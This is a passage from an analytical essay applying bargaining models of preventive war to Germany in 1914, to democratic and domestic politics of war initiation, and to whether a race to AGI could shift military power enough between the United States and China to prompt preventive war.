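Fearon argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary had reason to fear the peace in the Balkans that would follow Russia's rise. A stronger Russia would still have suffered in a war, so it might never have attacked either country. But it could have supported Serbia and the other Slavic states more aggressively, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it.

German and Austro-Hungarian leaders thought such a policy could destroy Austria-Hungary, which governed millions of Czechs, Poles, Croats, Serbs and other Slavs. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and many Serbs hoped to unite with the South Slavs across the border. If Austria-Hungary broke up, Germany would lose its only dependable ally among the great powers and the army that was supposed to hold off Russia while Germany attacked France. The expected shift in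 power therefore included both the growth of Russia's forces and the possibility that this growth would let Russia weaken or eliminate Germany's main ally.

Russia might have avoided a war by promising not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon argues that such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. It would have been hard to monitor, because a government can encourage a nationalist movement without leaving much trace. Once Russia was stronger, it would also have been tempted to push further, whatever its leaders had intended in 1914.

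Other concessions were easier to check. Lee lists better terms of trade, technology transfers and arms limits as ways for a rising state to compensate a declining one. Russia could have offered to renew its trade treaty with Germany, which favored German exporters and was due to expire around 1917, but this would not have restored the few weeks that the German plan needed. Slower railway building would have, and Germany could have watched the construction. But Russia had promised France that it would build those railways in return for the loans, so slowing construction to reassure Germany would have weakened the alliance that protected Russia from Germany.

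### Whether the shift was large and fast enough

Nobody in Berlin estimated the probability of victory, and we cannot calculate it from the figures for men and trains. If we treat France and Russia as a single rising state, with p as their chance of winning, we can still use the models to work out what German leaders would have had to believe.

Moltke thought Germany had a fair chance in 1914 and a poor one by 1917. Suppose he had put p at 0.4 in 1914 and 0.7 in 1917, with δ at 0.96. Krainin's condition for a multi-year shift then holds if war would destroy less than about 18 percent of the value at stake. Powell's single-year condition is stricter. If p rose by 0.1 a year, even very patient states would meet it only if war destroyed less than about 9 percent of that value.

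A government that expected to win in a few months might have accepted figures like these, but one that foresaw four years of fighting could not have, unless it valued what it was defending far above the lives and money it would lose. Moltke himself had doubts about a short war, and in a memorandum of late July 1914 he warned that a general war would damage European civilization for decades.

Moltke's belief that war was unavoidable may explain why he still wanted one. If war will come anyway, waiting only postpones the destruction, and even a small expected fall in the chance of victory can justify fighting now. Moltke feared a later war more than a later peace, so his reasoning differs from Fearon's mechanism. Bethmann Hollweg's worry that Russia would keep growing and pressing on Germany is closer to the model.

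War is also possible when neither Krainin's condition nor Powell's holds. With these numbers, if Russia, as the rising side, makes all the demands, as in Fearon's model, Germany would fight in 1914 as long as war destroyed less than about two-thirds of the value at stake. Germany's decision could therefore depend as much on how hard it expected Russia to bargain later as on how many troops it expected Russia to have.

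### Why 1914 and not earlier

1905 looks like a much better year than 1914 for a German preventive war against Russia. Russia had lost its war with Japan, a revolution had broken out, and France could have expected little Russian help. Germany quarreled with France over Morocco that year but did not attack. In 1909 it threatened Russia in a crisis over Bosnia, and Russia backed down. Germany also did not go to war during another Moroccan crisis in 1911 or during the Balkan Wars.

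A state has an opportunity to attack when its rival is weak, but the preventive motive comes from expecting the rival to become strong. In 1905 few people expected Russia to recover as fast as it did. Germany was also the rising state at sea. According to Levy, German leaders feared that Britain would destroy their growing fleet in a surprise attack like the one on Denmark's fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. They therefore had a reason to avoid war with Britain until their fleet was stronger.

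By 1912 Russia's recovery was plain, but Germany could still improve its position. In 1913 it passed the largest peacetime army increase in its history, which added well over 100,000 men. Most of them were in uniform by 1914, while the French and Russian increases would take longer to have their full effect. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that German leaders waited to go to war until their military advantage peaked.

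In a version of Fearon's model, this could delay a war. Suppose p fell slightly from 1912 to 1914 as the German army grew, and would then have risen by 0.1 a year until 1917. Suppose also that war destroys 15 percent of the value, the discount factor δ is 0.96, and the rising side makes all the demands.

| Year | Franco-Russian chance of victory | Germany's payoff from fighting that year | The most it could get by waiting |
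|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.45 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| 1913 | 0.42 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 1914 | 0.40 | 12.8 | 11.2 |

With these invented numbers, Germany does better to wait in 1912 and 1913, because it will be in a stronger position the following year. In 1914 it expects to lose more by waiting than the other side can compensate it for, so it fights. German leaders could have followed this pattern by making the same calculation afresh each year, without planning a war years in advance.

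Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army, but could not be sure that Austria-Hungary would fight over Morocco or some other German interest. The 1914 crisis also solved this problem, because the quarrel after Sarajevo was Austria-Hungary's own. This advantage, which Bethmann Hollweg had mentioned to Riezler, depended on an assassination that nobody in Berlin had planned.

### A buildup in plain view

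Russia's growing power was partly exogenous, since the country had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million and a fast-growing economy. But its government chose to turn this growth into soldiers and railways, and did so publicly. The Duma, Russia's parliament, voted on the Great Program. In March 1914 a German newspaper, the *Kölnische Zeitung*, warned that Russia would be ready for war in three or four years. In June the Russian war minister inspired a newspaper article, through which he boasted of Russian strength and urged France to be ready too. He was trying to influence a French political dispute over the length of military service, but the Kaiser read the article as proof that Russia and France were preparing to attack.

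In Debs and Monteiro's model, a visible buildup of this size should not lead to war, because Russia would expect an attack and decide not to arm. Russia went ahead anyway. The model assumes that the state that arms has only one rival and would keep its present strength if it held back, but Russia would have fallen behind if it had done nothing, since Germany was enlarging its own army in 1913. Russia had also seen in 1909 what a stronger Germany could demand. It had to satisfy France as well, and Germany never told it plainly that completing the program would mean war.

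The political scientist Patrick McDonald, in *Complicating Commitment* (2011), explains the problem through public finance. The Russian state owned most of the country's railways and drew a large income from them and other property, so it could pay for arms without asking as much of taxpayers. The German government found it hard to keep up because it needed new taxes, which meant bargaining with the Reichstag and the federal states. In McDonald's account, the shift in power resulted from Russia's choice to arm, but Germany could not rely on a promise to stop because the Russian government faced few domestic limits that would have made it believable.

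The case fits poorly with the claim that only hidden buildups lead to preventive war, because German leaders knew about Russia's buildup of troops and railways. They did not know whether Russia would fight for Serbia in 1914, and this uncertainty had more to do with how the crisis turned into a war.

### Bluff and misreading

On July 21, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austro-Hungarian threats or military measures against Serbia. Fearon argues that German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to give them even if it did not intend to fight. On July 18, Jagow had told Lichnowsky to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Lichnowsky reported on July 26 that Britain might join France and Russia, Bethmann Hollweg suspected that France and Britain thought Germany was bluffing and were bluffing in return.

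Bethmann Hollweg was also hiding how strongly Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary. If people knew, the Social Democrats might oppose the war at home and British opinion would turn against Germany. So he avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and pretended to go along with proposals for a conference. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29. By then Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and backing down had become much harder.

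Fearon thinks that the preventive motive made Germany much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria-Hungary's action against Serbia. Suppose a local victory over Serbia is worth 15 to Germany, a general war 12, and a compromise 14. Germany should then support Austria-Hungary only if the chance of a general war is below one-third. If Russia's expected growth lowers the value of a compromise to 12.5, Germany should accept a chance of up to five-sixths, though it still prefers the compromise to a certain war. If the value of a compromise falls below 12, Germany prefers even a certain war, and the preventive motive is enough by itself to cause one.

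Fear of losing the chance to strike first played a smaller part. Fearon points out that Europe had been at peace for years with much the same weapons, and that leaders did not worry about striking first until late in the crisis. Even then, they had political reasons to let the other side move first. He thinks the perceived advantage of striking first mainly narrowed the bargaining range, so that a few military measures meant to show resolve were enough to push the two sides into war.

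### Historians and political scientists on the cause

Fischer made German responsibility the center of the debate over the war's origins with *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961). In *War of Illusions* (1969) he argued that Germany tried to defeat its rivals before they became too strong, but also to make itself the dominant power in Europe. He thought the rivals' growing strength explained the timing of the war, but that German leaders sought conquest and did not act mainly from fear. If he is right, Russian restraint in the Balkans would not have satisfied Germany, and the commitment problem explains less about the war than the documents suggest.

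Copeland gives security a much larger role. He argues that German leaders, above all Bethmann Hollweg, deliberately brought on a general war because they expected Russia to overtake Germany for good, and that they arranged for Russia to take the blame. A difficulty for this argument is that on the night of July 29–30, after Grey's warning, Bethmann Hollweg sent telegrams urging Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. Copeland treats those telegrams as part of the effort to shift blame. But Bethmann Hollweg may equally have been willing to risk a war with France and Russia, and drawn back when Britain was likely to join.

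Levy's 1990 article on the preferences of the powers in July 1914 supports the second reading. He concluded that German leaders most wanted a local war in the Balkans, then a continental war against France and Russia, then a negotiated settlement, and last a world war that included Britain. Their mistaken hope that Britain would stay neutral was therefore critical, and they recognized the mistake only when little time was left to change course. In his later work on preventive war, Levy argues more strongly that German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted that Russia mobilize first.

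The political scientist John Vasquez applies a stricter test in *Was the first world war a preventive war?* He calls a war preventive only if the preventive motive was the primary cause and any other causes were absent or clearly less important. He applies this test to individual German leaders rather than to Germany as a whole, and finds the basis for another explanation in Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had urged war on Serbia some 25 times in 1913 alone. But Austria-Hungary would hardly have attacked Serbia despite Russian opposition without German support, and fear of Russia helps explain why Germany gave it.

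Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility for the war more widely. Clark describes Serbian officials' links to the assassins, French encouragement of Russia, and Russian military preparations that began before Austria-Hungary declared war. He argues that every government took risks without understanding how others would respond. Critics such as Annika Mombauer reply that Germany and Austria-Hungary made the first decisions for war and that the others were mostly reacting. Clark's evidence is compatible with a preventive motive in the German decision, but it suggests that a model with one frightened state and one passive rival is too simple.

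### Why Russia did not buy time

A rising state should make concessions to put off a fight until it is stronger. Russia did this in 1909, and it also restrained Serbia during the Balkan Wars. In July 1914 Russia had more to gain by waiting than any other power, yet it stood firm.

Levy and the historian William Mulligan examined this choice in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017). Russian leaders had come to doubt that further concessions would gain them time. At a meeting of ministers on July 24, Alexander Krivoshein, the influential minister of agriculture, argued that past concessions had not secured peace and that Russia should now take a firmer line. Russia might also have lost its influence in the Balkans if it retreated again, and France might have doubted its value as an ally. Russian leaders thought that giving way would lead to more demands,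 whereas in Fearon's model a concession has no effect on the rival's later demands because both sides already know everything about each other.

Jack Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) found that all the continental powers saw 1914 as a better time to fight than later. This is puzzling because if Germany's prospects were getting worse, those of France and Russia should have been getting better, and they should have wanted to wait. But each power looked at a different part of the situation. A war that began in the Balkans would pull in Russia from the start, so France could count on its ally, and part of Austria-Hungary's army would be busy in Serbia. France and Russia could not be sure of such good conditions in a later crisis, even with more troops. Two states compared on a single measure of power cannot both expect to decline, but alliances make it possible for both sides to expect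 this, and the rising side may then be unwilling to concede much to delay war.

### Russia's performance in the war

Russia mobilized faster than Germany expected and invaded East Prussia in mid-August 1914. Moltke sent two corps from the western front to help stop the invasion, so they missed the Battle of the Marne, where the German attack on France failed. To that extent, German planners were right to worry about Russian speed. But before the two corps arrived, the German army in the east had destroyed one of the two invading Russian armies at Tannenberg and taken about 90,000 prisoners.

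In 1915 Germany and Austria-Hungary drove Russia out of Poland while many Russian units were short of shells and even rifles. Russia did much better against Austria-Hungary, and nearly broke its army in 1914 and again in 1916. A revolution overthrew the tsar in March 1917, the year German planners had feared most. A year later the new Bolshevik government made peace on German terms.

The war itself exhausted Russia and prevented it from completing the program, so Russia's wartime weakness does not show that the fear was groundless. German leaders also expected Russia to be weak in 1914, which was part of their reason for acting then. Stronger evidence against the fear comes from problems that extra recruits and railways would not have solved, such as a shortage of trained officers, weak industry and a government that had barely survived a revolution nine years earlier. German leaders could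 see all of these problems, but they seem to have paid more attention to how quickly Russia was growing. Levy suggests that this is common, because leaders who cannot know how strong a rival will become often judge by how fast it is rising.

German leaders' worst mistake was about the war itself, which they hoped would be short and would not involve Britain. The war was long, Britain fought against them, about ten million people died, and Germany lost. With p at 0.4 and 0.7, as in the earlier example, Germany could be right about Russia's growth and still be wrong to fight if war destroyed much more than its leaders assumed.

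### From 1914 to other cases

Russia's growth was gradual, but its known completion date gave German leaders something like a deadline. They repeatedly mentioned 1917, or "two or three years", although no single gun or railway line would have changed the balance. A government that fears a rival's new weapon usually has no such date. In Bas and Coe's model of weapons programs, not knowing when the weapon will be ready can make an attacker wait too long. This uncertainty could also produce several false deadlines, each of which might seem like the last chance to act.

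In 1914, German leaders also acted on a forecast that nobody could check. Russia could not have disproved the prediction that it would dominate Europe by 1917, because its weakness in 1914 was consistent with that prediction. Better intelligence would have helped only if it had changed the forecast, for example by showing that Russian industry could not supply a larger army.

Other features of the case were specific to 1914. Germany had a plan to defeat a great power within weeks, before the enemy could do much harm to German cities. No comparable plan exists against a state with a secure second strike. The threat also came from mass armies that moved on fixed railway timetables, so a change in how fast Russia could mobilize could upset the whole German plan.

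Alliances make it still harder to apply the case elsewhere. Levy reports the hypothesis that a shift in power is more dangerous between two dominant states than among several, because a declining state among several can look for allies and has to worry that a war would weaken it and benefit the others. Europe in 1914 had several great powers, but alliances had already divided most of them into two groups. Germany could find few new allies, and its one dependable ally, Austria-Hungary, was certain to fight in the July crisis because the quarrel with Serbia was its own.

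## Regime type, domestic politics and leaders

The models of preventive war discussed so far treat each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, the people who decide to go to war may bear few of its costs, and its result may determine whether they stay in power. Elected governments may therefore respond to decline differently from dictatorships, and one leader may respond differently from another in the same office.

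### The claim about democracies

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that no democratic great power had ever started a preventive war against a strong opponent, although leaders of declining authoritarian states had usually preferred preventive war. In Schweller's account, a declining democracy accommodates a democratic challenger, as Britain did with the United States. Against an authoritarian challenger, it builds up its own forces or looks for defensive allies. Schweller did not expect democratic opinion to prevent attacks on weak states.

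One reason is that voters supply the soldiers and the taxes, so they should be especially reluctant to fight when nobody has attacked them and the argument for war depends on a forecast. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, adds that an elected leader may get little credit even for a successful preventive war, because nobody can prove that a worse one would have come later. A legislature may also refuse its consent, and public debate makes a surprise attack difficult. Schweller's other main reason is that citizens of a democracy are morally repelled by killing large numbers of people merely because they assume their future safety requires it.

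Elections may also shorten a leader's time horizon. Levy points out that leaders suffer the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the harm from delay to their successors. In Fearon's example, where p rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and fighting costs each side 2, the declining state attacks when δ is 0.9. With a shorter time horizon, represented by a δ below 0.8, it would keep the peace, because fighting would be worth less to it than the first year's yield, all of which the rising state could offer it.

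Schweller's cases include the German move into the Rhineland in 1936. Britain's prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said that year that campaigning for rearmament would have lost him an election, and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, later wrote that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to use force. But the historian Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was by then much stronger than Britain and France combined. If so, any kind of government might have decided against using force.

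### The American nuclear monopoly

American officials debated preventive war against the Soviet Union for about a decade after 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project to build the atomic bomb, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no state outside its firm alliances have such weapons. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret strategy paper, projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by the middle of 1954. It still ruled out a surprise attack, which it said many Americans would find repugnant. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators and removed the head of the Air War College, who had advocated it in public.

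Silverstone doubts that morality was decisive in keeping the United States from attacking the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in July 1947. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, two senior officials recommended a plan that called for about 100 bombs, but the country had 50, and 32 aircraft that could deliver them. An attack might have left the Soviet army free to overrun Western Europe.

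By 1953 the American arsenal was much larger, and President Eisenhower raised the idea of preventive war in a memorandum that Powell quotes. Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the country to war or dictatorship, and wondered whether the government would then have a duty to start a war at the best moment. His administration rejected the idea the following year. The case fits Schweller's claim, but an elected president did seriously consider preventive war.

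### Israel in 1956

*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal, 2001) uses Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign to examine the claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars. Egypt had agreed in September 1955 to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia. Israel, a democracy, attacked Egyptian forces in the Sinai Peninsula on October 29, 1956, and British and French aircraft joined the offensive two days later (Golani, 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*).

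Israeli leaders had a strong preventive motive because they thought another war with Egypt was inevitable and at first could not get arms from France or the United States to match Egypt's. The historian Mordechai Bar-On, author of *The Gates of Gaza*, traces the road to war back to the Czech arms deal. Levy concludes that the preventive motive may have been necessary for the war, but that other conditions were also necessary. He considers Schweller's claim too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states.

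Other research gives the preventive motive less weight. Laron's *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army was having serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. *The Domestic Sources of Israel's Decision to Launch the 1956 Sinai Campaign* (2015) treats domestic causes as equally important. Mass immigration had led to a severe economic crisis, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army formed a coalition for war. They had different interests, but all thought a war would serve their aims. Quillette (2026) counts 1956 among three wars that Israel planned as attempts to rearrange the regional order.

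The war is also evidence that democracies can plan an attack in secret. Representatives of Israel, France and Britain agreed on the plan at Sèvres, near Paris. According to *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*, Eden, by then Britain's prime minister, had the British copy of the agreement destroyed. He suffered politically only after the war had failed, and resigned in January 1957.

### Which wars count

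Schweller's definition of war requires at least 1,000 battle deaths, so it includes the Sinai campaign but excludes Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, which was clearly preventive. Counting only great powers would exclude Israel altogether, and counting only strong opponents would exclude the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they leave very few wars to test the claim against. Suppose that one in five declining great powers was a democracy, that regime type made no difference, and that declining great powers started six preventive wars. There would still be about a 26 percent chance that none of the six attackers was a democracy. The real cases are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because several belong to the same world war.

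The debate over Iraq shows how far moral objections can restrain a democracy. In October 2002, 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House voted to authorize force. Silverstone's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) analyzes the debate transcripts and finds that 22 percent of senators and 23 percent of representatives rejected preventive war on principle and opposed attacking Iraq without an imminent threat. Most supporters linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, though many admitted that this threat was hard to prove.

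Silverstone found the same pattern in public opinion. In a November 2003 survey, 76 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. But when the question specified chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 percent supported force and 43 percent opposed it. Against an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47 percent supported force and 43 percent opposed it. Republicans and conservatives mostly supported force, while Democrats and liberals mostly opposed it. Many Americans therefore seem to oppose preventive war in principle but support it against particular enemies.

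*Preventive War and the Political Costs of War Initiation* (2008) notes that US presidential candidates from both parties still treated preventive war as a viable option after the disappointing result in Iraq. The United States later joined Israel in bombing Iran in 2025 and 2026. After these cases, the claim that democracies never start preventive wars is no longer defensible. But the record is still consistent with Schweller's narrower view that they do not start them against strong opponents.

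### How voters respond to the target's government

Survey experiments can test one part of this argument directly, because researchers can change a single fact about the target and leave everything else the same. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, defend a line of research that includes their influential 2013 study. In that study, 762 British and 1,273 American adults read about a country close to developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and all then said whether they would support a military strike.

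| | Support for striking a nondemocracy | Support for striking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| British adults | about 34 percent | about 21 percent |
| American adults | about 53 percent | about 42 percent |

People saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. They did not expect a strike on a democracy to be much more costly or more likely to fail. Later studies in many countries also found that people were less willing to attack democracies.

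Brian Rathbun and two colleagues argued in 2025 that race explains this result, because respondents assume that a democracy is mostly white. Tomz and Weeks reanalyzed their data. Describing the target as a democracy lowered support by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the description left out race and by 0.25 points when it included race, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second, larger survey, the effect of democracy looked weaker when the target was mostly nonwhite, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence so far favors Tomz and Weeks, though it does not rule out a smaller role for race.

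These experiments support Schweller's idea that democracies treat democratic and authoritarian challengers differently. They give less support to his view that voters find preventive attack repugnant, since about half of the Americans surveyed supported striking a nondemocracy that had not attacked anyone. However, the imagined country did not yet have nuclear weapons, and respondents faced no risk of retaliation. Support could be much lower for a strike on a state that could destroy American cities.

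### When a government gains from war at home

A government can also prefer war because peace would weaken its hold on power. Powell models a state with two factions, one of which governs. The governing faction can accept a peaceful share of what the state is disputing with another state, or it can fight. It keeps power with probability r if it accepts, and with probability r′ if it fights and the state wins. If the state loses, both factions get nothing.

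Whichever faction governs must give the other at least a share λ of the state's resources, to dissuade it from a coup or civil war. This share is at most one-half. As before, d is the fraction of the value that war destroys, but p is now the chance that the state with the two factions wins. No settlement satisfies both the governing faction and the other state if

d[r(1 − λ) + (1 − r)λ] < p(1 − d)(r′ − r)(1 − 2λ).

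The left side is what the governing faction loses because war destroys part of the value. The right side is what it gains because a victory makes it more likely to stay in power. The condition can hold only if r′ is greater than r.

Suppose p is 0.7, d is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, and victory would raise the governing faction's chance of keeping power from 0.4 to 0.9. The left side is 0.1 × (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.044. The right side is larger, at 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.189, so the faction fights.

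The other state could expect 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from a war, so the most it would concede for peace is 0.73.

| | The best peace on offer | War |
|---|---|---|
| The state as a whole | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| The governing faction | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| The rival faction | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The state as a whole would do better to settle, but the governing faction expects to lose power if it does. Even the entire disputed good would be worth only 0.44 to that faction. The rival faction could solve the problem by promising the governing faction 0.47 of the 0.73, which would still leave the rival with 0.26 instead of 0.16. But once in power, the rival would have no reason to keep that promise. This is the same commitment problem as in preventive war, except that it arises between factions inside one state and does not require any change in the balance between the two states.

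With these numbers, a rise of only about 12 percentage points in the faction's chance of keeping power after victory is enough to cause war. But if war would destroy more than about a third of the value, a settlement is possible even with the full rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Destructive weapons therefore weaken this motive too. A larger guaranteed share for the losing faction also makes war less likely, because it reduces the value of holding power.

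Regime type may matter partly because it affects the guaranteed share. A party that loses an election usually keeps its property, its freedom and a chance of returning to power, while a deposed dictator may lose everything. Fearon gives a different reason in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013). A ruler who lives off taxes gains new taxpayers by conquering territory, but conquest does little to lower taxes or improve services for the citizens of a democracy.

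Powell's model also leaves out the common case where a state survives a lost war but its leader loses power. Levy cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. This should make elected leaders more cautious about wars they might lose, and it may help explain why democracies have chosen weak targets.

### Domestic bargaining over military spending

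Domestic politics can also cause the decline that leads a government to consider war. In Chapman, Moser and McDonald's *The domestic politics of strategic retrenchment, power shifts, and preventive war* (2015), a government bargains with another state while bargaining with an opposition at home for the taxes that pay for its forces. In a domestic crisis, the opposition can ask for more in return for those taxes. The government may then have to choose between giving up power at home and cutting its commitments abroad (retrenchment).

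In Fearon's model the odds of winning a war change for reasons outside the model, but in the model of Chapman and colleagues they depend partly on a political deal. A government that expects to lose its funding also expects to be weaker later, even if its rival does not grow stronger. If it cannot trust the rival to show restraint, it has a reason to fight while it can still pay for a war. Germany's difficulty in raising taxes for its army before 1914 had a similar effect.

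A brief from the Belfer Center reports that most great powers in acute decline retrenched, and that they did much better than those that tried other policies. The comparison may overstate the benefits of retrenchment, since states with milder rivals can retrench more safely. Critics also fear that retrenchment discourages allies and encourages enemies, and it may be unpopular at home even when it would work.

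### What leaders believe

In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Rachel Whitlark argues that individual leaders' beliefs about nuclear proliferation are central to decisions about attacking nuclear programs. In her account, leaders form these beliefs before they take office, and the beliefs affect whether they seriously consider an attack when a program comes close to success. Some leaders think almost any new nuclear state is dangerous, while others expect deterrence to work. They also differ over whether a particular enemy can be deterred.

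American policy toward China's nuclear program changed between Kennedy and Johnson. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be a disaster and had his officials sound out the Soviet Union about joint action, though he never ordered an attack. Johnson was less alarmed, and in September 1964 he and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The presidents' different beliefs can explain the change, but Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace.

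The Osirak raid is a better comparison because the alternative leader, Shimon Peres, faced the same facts at the same time. Peres, who led the Israeli opposition, privately urged Begin not to attack. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had also opposed a raid. Begin went ahead because he believed Israel could not live with an Iraqi bomb. The raid took place three weeks before an election that Begin narrowly won, so his critics accused him of using it to win votes. That charge fits Powell's faction model, but Begin had held his view of the danger for years.

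One can object that a state's situation matters far more than its leader. Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson had different beliefs, but none attacked the Soviet Union or China. Leaders may also seem more important than they are because historians study their words closely. And voters and parties influence which beliefs leaders hold, because they help choose who takes office.

The bargaining models suggest when each side of this dispute is likely to be right. If two patient leaders agree that war would destroy 20 percent of the value, one who expects p to rise by 0.2 may keep the peace, while one who expects 0.3 attacks, because Powell's threshold lies between the two. But if both think that war would destroy half of the value, no shift they expect can reach the threshold. Leaders' beliefs should therefore matter most when the target is weak enough that the losses from an attack look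 bearable, as Iraq was in 1981.

Leaders also differ in their willingness to gamble. Levy cites evidence that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that political leaders take excessive risks to keep the position they have. Decline looks like a loss, so leaders may be more willing to fight than the models predict.

### An elected government and a one-party state

Either the United States or China could expect the other to reach AGI first. Schweller's theory predicts that the United States would build up its own forces and strengthen its alliances if it were falling behind, and that China's leaders would be more willing to attack if China were falling behind.

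The evidence since 1945 offers little support for that prediction about China. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but did not, and in the 1980s it fell further behind the United States without starting a war to stop its decline. Both elected and one-party governments have avoided preventive war against strong nuclear rivals. The strength of the target predicts these decisions better than the type of government does.

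Public opinion would probably restrain an American president less in a dispute with China than in one with a democracy. Congress may not be much of an obstacle either, at least to a single strike, since President Trump bombed Iran in June 2025 without asking it for authorization. We know less about Chinese opinion. According to an abstract in National Affairs, a survey experiment in mainland China suggests that earlier studies overstated how much the public would oppose using nuclear weapons in a real clash. People who personally oppose using them may still approve if their government decides to.

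Powell's faction model is hard to apply to China because outsiders can't tell how secure its leaders are. A Chinese leader can lose power to rivals in the party and may have more to lose than a defeated American president, so a war that helped him keep power would be more attractive. But a leader who is already secure gains nothing at home from a victory. Xi Jinping has had no presidential term limit since 2018, which may make him more secure and so weaken his domestic motive for war. It may also strengthen his preventive motive by making him care more about China's position in 20 years.

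In the closest American precedents, the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs, the elected government already had the weapon and the one-party state was trying to catch up. The nearest great-power case in the other direction is the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when Stalin learned from spies that the United States was building an atomic bomb. The two countries were allies against Germany, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a one-party state would do in peacetime.

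## Would AGI shift military power far enough?

Under Powell's condition, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is too small to cause war if fighting would destroy at least half of the value at stake. A war between nuclear states could easily destroy that much. To meet the condition, AGI would probably have to free the leading state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, not just improve its army.

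### Who would fall behind

In the models, the state that expects to get AGI first (the leader) is the rising state, even if it is already stronger than its rival. The rival (the follower) is the declining state.

American companies have the most advanced models, so China is more likely to be the follower. The United States could also fall behind if a Chinese laboratory reached AGI first or China put the technology to better use. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to exploit it better themselves. They would then have no preventive motive, because they would not expect to decline.

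A third nuclear state could be the follower without taking part in the race. Because Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, Russia relies heavily on its nuclear weapons to limit what the United States can demand. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and national security, noted that Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also move missiles on trucks and the United States also uses silos and bombers. A new way to find submarines would therefore threaten Britain's whole deterrent but only part of the others'.

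### The case for a very large shift

Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND told the US Senate that AGI could upset the balance of power in two ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony based on a paper with Joel Predd, Mitre warned first of a "wonder weapon" that would suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyber capability good enough to disable a rival's means of striking back in cyberspace. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers.

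AGI might also cause a broader change as armed forces adopt it, for example by helping forces that search at the expense of forces that hide. Mitre expects this kind of change to favor the states that adopt AGI best, which may not include the state that invents it.

Neither change is necessarily large enough to meet Powell's condition. A state that lost its cyber forces would still have its missiles, and an advantage that depends on adoption takes time to build. The stronger claim is that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state could secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep that position indefinitely. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines the term more narrowly, by the size of the advantage alone. Under this definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal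 at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

Some argue that a system far more capable than people might invent weapons or defenses that nobody can now foresee, and so make existing nuclear forces useless. *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, surveys arguments of this kind. One is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat the prospect of one state dominating all others as a threat that its rivals could not accept.

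Pruet and colleagues give a more specific example, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate. The United States is still building its Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last of the twelve planned boats first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service. A better superconductor, for example, could make it practical to detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull over large areas. The paper assumes the speedup for illustration and does not forecast when it might happen.

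*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, predicts that automated research could put the American military decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Like skeptics, however, it holds that this lead would be decisive only if it could overcome the strongest nuclear deterrent those rivals could build.

### Fearon's reply

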